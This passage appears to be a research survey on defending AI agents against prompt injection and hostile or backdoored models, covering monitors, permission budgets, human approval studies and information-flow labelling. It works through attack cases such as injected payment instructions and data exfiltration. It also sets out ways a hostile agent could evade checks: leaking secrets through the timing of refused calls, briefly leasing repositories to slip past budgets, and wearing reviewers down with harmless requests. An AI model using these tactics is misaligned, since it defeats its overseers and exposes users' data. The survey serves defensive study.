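- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor, which handles them one by one.
- Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- The attacker can't see any effect of a refused request.
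- The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps. Showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
- A fresh session clears everything that the model retains from untrusted text.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and a difference in the number of messages doesn't by itself count as a leak. Dongol has a version that covers timing, but it requires that the plan's choice of steps not depend on the secrets.

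The guarantee holds when each injected instruction is a single tool call. If an instruction is a whole program, it can overwrite a value that the plan later sends, so that a message the plan is permitted to send leaks the secret. The guarantee holds again if the system runs such programs on a copy of the memory that it discards afterwards, and if it restricts reads as well as tool calls.

Two exclusions matter more than these for a worst-case agent.

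In some agents, including Codex and the agent in the build example, the model chooses every call. These agents have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with, and the theorem doesn't apply. One could rebuild the agent in the build example around a fixed plan, but it is hard to plan a repair before anyone knows what is broken. A fence would still stop these agents from using the withdrawn tools, but it would give no assurance about what they had sent earlier.

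In Dongol's formal model, the content of an injected call may depend on any secret in memory, but its timing depends only on how many steps have passed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI model that decides when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's response. For example, it might wait for a refusal and then try something else, or obey only if a customer's balance exceeds a million.

The fence may well hold against adaptive models too, because the monitor refuses injected calls whenever they occur. Dongol leaves this question to future work. One possible weakness is timing, since each refused call delays the plan's next step. A model that makes more of these calls when a secret number is large could reveal the number to anyone who can time the plan's own messages.

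### Harmful actions that leak nothing

A monitor can prevent every leak and still let a prompt-injected agent pay the wrong person. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, November 2026), a companion paper from the same month, extends the comparison to the agent's effects, such as payments, messages and deletions. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever the attacker's text can change what it does, the reference agent could have had the same sequence of trusted inputs and effects, possibly after reading different untrusted text.

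Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory. If the agent obeys, it still passes, because an attacker could have simply put Mallory's name in the payee field. The weakness is then in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names. If the invoice makes the agent pay both Bob and Mallory, or delete the email afterwards, the agent fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent do either.

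The definition of relative integrity has a serious gap when the agent itself may be hostile. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what is on the invoice meets the definition, because no outsider's text affects its behaviour. Dongol classifies this as a bug, not a vulnerability, which is reasonable in a study of prompt injection, but a backdoored model could behave this way. A stronger definition, which requires the reference to reproduce every run, would reject the agent.

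The fence theorem also holds for integrity under the same conditions, and the fence has the same drawback. In a banking test from the AgentDojo benchmark, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker too. A fence on payments blocks both that payment and the legitimate one. A list of approved payees allows the legitimate payment but doesn't prevent a second payment to someone on the list.

An attack can break either secrecy or integrity while leaving the other intact. A rule that lets the agent fetch only one harmless web address stops leaks, but an injection can still violate integrity by making the agent fetch that address when the task doesn't require it. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, broke secrecy but not integrity, because the user's data left in a kind of request that the assistant makes anyway.

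Passing both tests is not always enough. Dongol replayed recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes a prompt that guards an account with an access code, and imagined a secret record behind each account. One input got past 43 selected defences, which used 36 different codes. Each leak and each effect, taken separately, has a counterpart in the reference, since someone who knows the code gets the record legitimately. But no single input to the reference opens all 43 accounts. Dongol's third property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects, so the agent fails it. The remedy is to have ordinary software compare the codes.

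The companion paper also analyses a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot. The agent could write to the file that held the approval settings without asking, so a permitted write could change what the monitor would refuse next. Any monitor whose decisions depend on past actions needs settings and a record of those actions that the agent cannot change.

### Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a language for rules that depend on earlier calls, and a monitor that enforces them. In the main example, an agent must send Alice the public part of a private report once. The rules limit the agent to one attempt, require the text to come from a tool that removes the private fields, and leave Alice's address blank until a particular directory lookup supplies it. If a later lookup returns a conflicting address, the monitor rejects that recipient for the rest of the task. A rule can also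 require that one kind of call, such as a review, come between two others, or that a person has approved the exact call.

When the agent proposes a call, it refers to stored values by name instead of supplying their contents. The monitor looks up the values, checks where they came from, and deducts the attempt from the quota before the tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, so the agent can't retry without limit by claiming errors.

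ClawLess's rule would block the agent's email once the agent had read the report. Agenra checks the origin of what the agent sends, so it lets the agent send the public version. Agenra would work less well for the build repair, because most of what a coding agent produces is new text that didn't come from a trusted tool.

When permissions can be used only a limited number of times, widening one can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete B and the second to delete A. The monitor searches them in order and uses the first that matches. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either item, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. But it can delete A a second time, which the original permissions didn't allow.

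Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check whether every sequence of calls that worked before a rule change still works after it. Of 51 changes that they wrote themselves, the check approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota for Alice's report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

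Agenra's core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The proofs cover the functions the running monitor uses, but each guarantee depends on something the application must supply.

| What the Lean core proves | What the application must get right |
|---|---|
| Every call it allows fits both the user's and the application's permissions, and no permission exceeds its quota | Each tool has only the effects that its declaration lists |
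| An address that fills the blank came from the designated lookup | The directory returns the right address |
| The text came from the required tool | The tool really removes the private fields |
| An approved change to the rules preserves earlier sequences of calls | Calls run one at a time, and services respond the same way under both sets of rules |

The Python software that translates the rules and passes calls to the core is also trusted. It separates the agent from the monitor using Python objects within one process, which Shivakumar and colleagues say does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Without a separate sandbox, an agent that may run downloaded scripts could therefore bypass the monitor.

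The core also can't supply a rule that the developer forgot. The main example requires the outgoing text to come from the privacy tool but doesn't restrict the tool's input. An attacker's text can therefore pass through the tool and reach Alice in place of the report. Adding a rule about the tool's input fixes this. Developers can look for such gaps by having Agenra explore every sequence of calls in a model of the application. For this example, the search took under a second for sequences of up to six events and about two and a half minutes for up to eight, so it is practical only for short tasks.

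Agenra was tried with language models before the rule about the text's origin was added. Fixed attacks made an unprotected Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and in none with Agenra. A simple guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand did equally well, so these trials don't show that the language works better than ordinary code. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks, whether it had either guard or none.

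## Granting and withdrawing authority during a task

The rules in the previous section only take permissions away. An agent repairing a build also has to gain permissions as it works, because nobody knows at the start what the repair will need. The failing test may depend on a private package or on code in a second repository. The permissions an agent should have, unlike those of a phone app, depend on the task, what the agent discovers, and whose agent it is. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who uses a small booking service and too loose for one who never wants the details sent.

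When an owner fixes permissions in advance, broad grants leave the agent with powers that it never uses but an attacker might. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Narrow grants make the agent stop and ask for permission. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control.

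Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the tools a task needs. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of 544 scenarios.

### Permissions for one task

An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out which permissions the task needs before the agent starts. Companies usually grant employees permissions by role because working them out for each task would be impractical.

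*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a design that grants a permission only if three checks all allow it. The first is a fixed limit for the user's department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. The third is a list of forbidden combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests.

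Noyan used 600 invented tasks at an invented company, with 15 permissions weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the total weight compared with granting everything. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent.

That measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had committed in advance to a standard for real use: the agent had to lack a needed permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting of the classifier met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission in only 11 per cent of tasks, but it granted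 at least one unnecessary permission in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small classifier.

The classifier removes nearly all the permissions that this method can remove. At its recommended setting, the average task kept permissions with a weight of about 4.9 out of 31, and only about 0.5 of that was surplus. The task requires the rest, and a hostile agent can misuse required permissions just as well as surplus ones.

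The rules forbidding certain combinations added nothing once the classifier was in place. With the classifier bypassed, they cut the limits of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. A department's limit often includes both halves of a forbidden pair, even if the task uses only one. Noyan concludes that a monitor should enforce these rules as the agent acts, and block the second half of a pair only after the agent has used the first.

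This classifier decides before the agent runs and reads nothing the agent wrote, so a hostile agent cannot influence its decision. But anyone who influences the task description can cause a wrong decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the same concern about task-scoped permissions in general, that someone may manipulate a prompt to request too broad a scope. Noyan's evaluation used only honest tasks, so it did not measure how much an attacker could obtain this way.

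### Narrowing freely, widening only with approval

Permissions computed at the start of a task can't cover needs that appear later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task, under a rule that depends on whether the change expands or restricts permissions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email lists. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the chat service Slack, so the policy has to widen. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy can narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and following it would require the policy to widen again.

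In Progent, a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and the system refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver checks whether a proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A policy update takes effect at once if it allows no new calls. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text misleads the model that writes the policies. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

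Progent reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with GPT-4o as the model. But in that trial the approver accepted every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Because the solver's check stopped nothing, the result is evidence that the model wrote good policies but provides little evidence about the check. When the policy stayed fixed after the start, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded, though that reviewer was presumably more attentive than a busy user.

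The guarantee covers only changes to the policy, so the initial policy may still be wrong. Shi, He and colleagues assume an honest user and a model that no attacker has altered. As in *Trident*, a hostile model that writes the rules can make them permissive, and only the owner's fixed rules limit it.

Narrowing a policy also doesn't undo what the agent has already done under it. If an agent loses permission to read customer records and later gains network access with the user's approval, it could still send out any records it read earlier, even though the new policy looks harmless.

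### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege design tracks this history and charges the agent for the authority it holds. The idea of charging for access predates AI agents. In 2004, an advisory report for the US intelligence community proposed giving staff risk tokens to spend on access to secret documents.

Each agent has three limits:

- The **baseline** is the authority that it holds all the time, at no charge.
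- The **envelope** is the most that it may hold unless the owner changes the policy.
- The **ceiling** is a set of combinations that it may never hold together. The organisation's security staff set it.

An agent that needs more than its baseline permissions asks the issuer, a trusted component that hands out short-lived credentials. The issuer first checks the envelope and the ceiling, then whether the agent's remaining budget covers the request. It grants the permission as a lease, which ends when the time runs out, the agent gives the permission back, or the agent's budget reaches zero.

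### The Rule of Two

The most important entry in the ceiling comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrusted input (*U*)
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (*S*)
- it can change things or communicate with the outside (*X*).

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get hostile text in, data worth stealing, and a way to get that data out.

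In the elastic design, a session keeps these properties after the agent gives up the permission that brought them. An agent that has read private code still has the code in its context when the lease ends, so the session keeps the property *S* until the system discards the context. Only the owner can start a new session, and any sub-agents inherit the properties, so the agent can't use either to escape them.

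Meta's version is a little more permissive. It lets an agent browse the web and then, in the same session, switch permanently to private data with its outside communication turned off. Parkinson and colleagues would refuse the switch because the session already has *U* and *X*. Their stricter rule is easier to defend in a worst-case design, since a hostile agent might have prepared another channel while it was still connected. If turning off communication closes every channel, the rule seems too strict.

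The Rule of Two has a larger gap, because Meta wrote it to defend against prompt injection. It lets an agent combine sensitive data with outside communication as long as the agent processes no untrusted input. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on production systems and reads only material from trusted authors. If the model has a backdoor, it can leak the data without any hostile input. A worst-case ceiling would have to forbid *S* and *X* together, which is close to ClawLess's rule against sending anything after reading a sensitive file. The elastic design can express that rule too, but doing so blocks more legitimate work.

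### What authority costs

Each permission has a weight *w*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). A lease on a permission lasts at most 60/*w* minutes, which is an hour for reading, 20 minutes for writing and less than seven minutes for administering.

The cost rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Let φ be the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. (If there are several forbidden combinations, the highest share counts.) The multiplier is

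*s* = 1/(1 − φ).

Under the Rule of Two, one property gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and two give 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3. All three would make the multiplier infinite, but the issuer will already have refused the request.

Repeated requests also become more expensive. A request made after earlier ones has the factor

*h* = 1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−*a*/30),

where the sum runs over all earlier requests, including refused ones, and *a* is the number of minutes since each. The total cost per minute is then

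ρ = *s* × Σ *h* *w*,

summed over everything the agent holds above its baseline. The agent pays from a budget of at most 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget could cover the new rate for ten minutes. If it can't, the request goes to the owner, who may add credit for it. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration.

They work through a build repair much like the running example. The repository is public, and the agent's baseline lets it read strangers' bug reports, so the session has property *U* from the start. Writing to a public repository adds *X*.

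| Minute | What the agent does | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Asks to read the code, to find the fault | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 46 | Asks to write as well, to submit the repair | 3 | 14 |
| 52 | Gives both permissions back | – | 0 |

Reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, but the request six minutes earlier raises the factor for writing to about 1.22, so the rate is about 14. The whole repair uses 93 units. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

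Suppose the agent then requests the customer records that the failing test uses. The issuer refuses, even after minute 52, because the session still has *U* and *X*. If the agent reads the records first, it can't submit the repair to the public repository. A developer who needs both has to approve a specific exception or have a trusted tool pass a cleaned-up version to a separate session. Starting a new session isn't enough if that session will read the same things.

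### What holds whatever the agent does

Let *e* be the total weight of the permissions that the agent holds above its baseline. Between times *t*₀ and *t*₁,

∫ *e* d*t* ≤ *b* + *r*(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + Δ,

where *b* is the budget at the start, *r* is the refill rate and Δ is any credit that the owner has added. The reason is simple. Every minute of holding one unit of weight costs at least one unit of budget, because neither *s* nor *h* is ever below 1, and the issuer withdraws everything when the budget is empty. The bound needs no cooperation from the agent.

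The bound is loose with these numbers. Over a day without extra credit, it allows 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 weight-minutes, an average weight of about 5.4. That is nearly enough to hold two write permissions around the clock, though the multipliers would put this over the limit in many sessions.

More seriously, the scheme limits how long the agent holds authority, and an agent can do harm quickly. In a second example from Parkinson and colleagues, a planted instruction makes an agent collect private code. The agent leases one more private repository each minute and keeps them all. After eight, it has too little budget left for another, and the issuer withdraws all eight when the budget runs out, about 18 minutes after the first request. A cleverer agent would hold each repository for ten seconds, copy what it wants into its context and give the lease back. By the same formulas, starting from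 a full budget, it could go through all 48 of the user's private repositories in eight minutes, using about 157 units, and the budget would not stop it.

The ceiling would still stop the agent from publishing the code, just as it prevented the leak in the original example. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can take seconds, and recommend putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

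Both guarantees depend on four assumptions: the agent can act only through the issuer, the baseline respects the ceiling, the properties are labelled correctly, and the issuer can withdraw credentials promptly. The first is the hardest to meet, because tool servers may keep their own keys.

The rest of the scheme depends on a cooperative planner. The issuer shows the planner how much of its budget each choice would use, how much its unused permissions are using, and the reason for any refusal. A planner that tries to conserve its budget would read before it writes and give permissions back early, as in the table. A hostile planner can ignore the charges or use them to look for sensitive data, since a high charge may reveal where that data is. It can also waste the budget to block legitimate work.

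Nobody has yet tested whether real agents respond to such prices. The figures in both examples come from a short simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal. They suggest an experiment with four groups of agents: one with no price information, one told only to use few privileges, one that sees prices, and one that sees prices and has an enforced budget. If the third group did as well as the fourth, price information alone would be worth providing, at least for agents that aren't hostile.

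### Asking a person

Progent's widenings, requests beyond the elastic budget and Meta's exception for agents that need all three properties can all depend on a person's approval. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of the permission prompts in its coding agent. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Testing whether they notice harmful commands requires deliberately including some in the prompts.

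Three studies did this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one with paid professional testers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers through social media for *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

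| Study | Reviewers | What they should have refused | Share they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One clearly dangerous command during a coding session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 with an ordinary prompt | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 who approved every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 40.3% |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic reviewer. Some of Yan's forbidden actions were ones a user might welcome. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages. Even so, these results make it hard to treat approval as a dependable barrier.

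Fatigue is part of the explanation. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

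*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

Sometimes no single request shows that an action is unsafe. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all as expected. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 43.3 per cent when the prompt also showed the exact arguments. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced them to 32.5 per cent, and a display that stated the combined consequence of the agent's actions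 reduced them to 24.2 per cent. The last reduction may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the combined-consequence display, which would be a lot for someone who sees hundreds of prompts a day.

Standing rules still left people with most of these decisions in Yan's study. For each of four kinds of action, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81.4 per cent of the rules. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. That was a higher share than among people who had been asked to approve every action from the start, though part of the group joined later without random assignment.

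Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that users would answer a few questions about the whole task more carefully than many about single commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

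### When the agent writes the request

These studies measured how people handle requests that nobody had tailored to them. A hostile agent can choose what to request, when, and often how to word it. It can make fifty harmless requests first and save the dangerous one for late in the day, when the reviewer is tired. The Singapore Consensus mentions work at Google DeepMind on anticipating such attacks, including attempts to tire reviewers or give them innocent-looking summaries.

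Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the issuer, not the agent, to write the explanation that the owner sees, using facts of its own such as the task, the permissions requested and the session's properties. The issuer can also combine requests. In their example of the stolen code, the owner gets one question about 22 private repositories during a task to summarise bug reports, which looks much stranger than 22 separate questions would.

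Anthropic's automatic reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the August study. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17 per cent, mostly because it read the user's words as permitting more than the user meant.

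A person who can widen the policy is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), as is a model that can overrule a refusal. A designer should assume the agent can do anything such a reviewer could approve, and should prevent the reviewer from approving actions that must never happen.

### Approving a tool or approving a call

The scope of an approval matters as well as who gives it. Dongol compares two agents that read an email, show Alice a reply and send it once she approves.

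With the first agent, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. If the email contains an instruction to send her private data, the model can follow it after she approves her reply but before the reply goes out. The attacker then receives the data, and the monitor blocks Alice's reply because the injected message used up the approval.

With the second agent, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call, and the monitor refuses any other message. This is secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but one who can also time them may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the injected call goes through and the message leaves one step early. This leak is small in most cases, but it would matter if the private data were one of a few possible values.

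Like the fence theorem, these results cover only agents that follow a fixed plan. A monitor can still hold a coding agent to the exact call that its user approved, but this gives little protection unless the approval covers the contents of files as well as their names. If the user approves running setup.py and the agent then edits the file, the approved command will run code that the user never saw.

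## Information flow: what a hostile agent can do with what it has read

Permissions and approvals determine whether an agent may open a file or send a message, but not what may happen to the file's contents afterwards. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data, passing the labels on to anything derived from it, and checking them before the data leaves the system or triggers an action.

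*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* found a failure of information flow in all eleven of the real attacks it analysed, on products including Microsoft Copilot, Devin and Claude Code. Its summary table lists excessive permissions, the next most common failure, for six. Information flow is a broad category that covers both secrets that leaked and outside text that steered the agent, and nearly every prompt injection involves one or the other. The count of six may be low, since the text links the ChatGPT memory flaw to excessive permissions and the table does not. Still, tighter permissions alone would not have prevented several of these attacks.

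### Labels and how they spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data two labels. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records how far its source is trusted. The labels have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Public data may flow into a secret document, and trusted data into an untrusted one, but not the reverse.

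If someone combines *x* and *y* to make *z*, then *z* gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

| Kind of label | *x* | *y* | Anything made from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, two levels | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Secrecy, by permitted reader | Alice, Bob, Carol | Bob, Carol, Dan | Bob, Carol |
| Trust, two levels | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
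| Trust, by possible author | Alice, Bob, Carol | Bob, Carol, Dan | Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan |

Before each tool call, a monitor checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues rely mainly on two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call with serious consequences only if everything that led to it is trusted. The permitted-flow rule lets data go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

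If the agent itself is hostile, the permitted-flow rule holds up better than the trusted-action rule. A model with a backdoor can pass the trusted-action rule because its harmful calls needn't involve any untrusted text. A designer could label everything the model produces as untrusted, but that would block every serious action. The permitted-flow rule compares the data with the recipient, regardless of why the agent is sending it.

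Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow a tool to send data out if the message satisfies the permitted-flow rule or if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. They reason that such a decision is probably what the user wanted. A hostile model could use this second rule to send secrets to anyone before it reads anything untrusted. A worst-case design would have to apply the permitted-flow rule to every message.

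### How everything gets every label

In an ordinary program, software can follow each value from one variable to the next. A language model computes each word from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context mattered. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that secrets in a model's context measurably affect its answers to unrelated requests. The only safe assumption is that the output depends on everything the model has read. If the context contains items *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, then

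ℓ(output) = ℓ(*c*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*c*₂) ⊔ ⋯ ⊔ ℓ(*c*ₙ).

Suppose the agent repairing the build reads the private source code, a web page of documentation and the customer records that the failing test uses. Everything it writes from then on is labelled both secret and untrusted, even the correction of a spelling mistake. Its output also goes back into its context, so the labels never become less restrictive during the session. Eventually all data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem called label explosion.

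Researchers have suggested estimating how much each input contributed to an output, for instance by removing the input and seeing what changes, or by examining the model's internals. These estimates are hard to trust if the model may be hostile, because it could behave differently during measurement. Costa and colleagues mention a safer method, which selects the messages that seem to matter and generates the answer again from those alone. Even if the model is hostile, the new answer can't contain text from the omitted messages, although the selection may reveal a little about them.

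Finer labels also help. If an email has one label for its date and another for its body, the agent can use the date without treating it as a stranger's text. An agent that browses the web could label text by the site it came from. But once several pieces of text are in the same context, the model's output carries all their labels.

### Declassification and endorsement

Some tasks require an exception to information flow rules. Declassification lowers the secrecy level of information, as when a company publishes a total calculated from private accounts. Endorsement lets the system treat some untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

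Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs for the agent. The user can endorse the email before the agent reads it, which takes one decision. Otherwise, reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, and the user has to approve ten separate actions. They provide no equivalent for declassification because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to ask the user about each call.

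*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signatures could support some exceptions, such as one for documentation signed by the company that wrote it. But a signature only proves who wrote a text, and the text may still be unsafe to follow.

The agent should not be able to grant either kind of exception itself. A person who approves a release has to approve the exact text, not an anonymised summary that the agent has yet to write, unless ordinary software does the anonymising. Endorsing an email also gives the agent permission to act, which a hostile agent can misuse even if the user is right that the email is harmless.

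### CaMeL and FIDES

The most effective way to limit label explosion so far is to keep labelled data out of the planner's context. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, does this with two models. One writes the program that CaMeL's interpreter runs, and the other processes untrusted text but can't call any tools. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads messages from a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's address, and sends a note to it. A planted message can change the extracted address, but it can't add a step to the program. The address keeps the label of the channel it came from, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call.

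*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee more exactly, as letting untrusted data decide which of the program's existing branches the agent takes but not create a new one. It also shows that the guarantee fails if one CaMeL agent passes untrusted data to another as part of an instruction.

FIDES hides only the tool results that would make the context's label more restrictive. It stores each one and shows the planner a name, such as "email 1", which the planner can pass to other tools without reading the contents. If the planner needs information from the email, it can open it and accept the new label, or send a separate model a question with a fixed set of answers. If the question is whether the email contains a meeting request, the yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit from the email's author, which a policy may treat as harmless.

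Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The drop from the first row to the second shows how much label explosion hurts performance. FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the rules had hardly restricted the basic agent and GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

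Without the rules, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, while with the rules none succeeded against either. This is partly because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

Published results differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. The developers of the rival system ran that comparison, using an adapted version of CaMeL. Task completion also depends on CaMeL's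 settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

Newer designs have reduced the drawbacks of these defences. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports task completion in a similar range to CaMeL's without dividing the agent into a planner and an executor. Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules so that it could take them into account. With o3-mini, their agent completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, against 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that must ask for approval before every consequential action.

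### Where label tracking misses a flow

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the planner. Hiding data from a hostile planner still helps somewhat, because it can't repeat customer records it has never read. It can only write steps that move the records, and the monitor checks those steps.

The monitor may still miss information that travels through a program's decisions rather than its data, as when an agent chooses between two harmless messages according to a customer's balance. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES covers only direct flows of data. They explain that a rule that also covered decisions would in effect forbid almost every public action after the agent has read a secret. ClawLess's rule imposes this restriction on network connections.

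CaMeL tracks some decisions, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses a case in which a secret prevents a step from running, so the interpreter never updates a label. They also point out that whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, which reveals one bit. One bit is a small leak, but CaMeL could retry and didn't track the retries, so nothing limited the total leaked.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A computer-checked proof shows that no program in the language lets secrets influence public results, apart from explicit exceptions and what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs in AgentDojo's banking tests, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with CaMeL's policy checks turned off.

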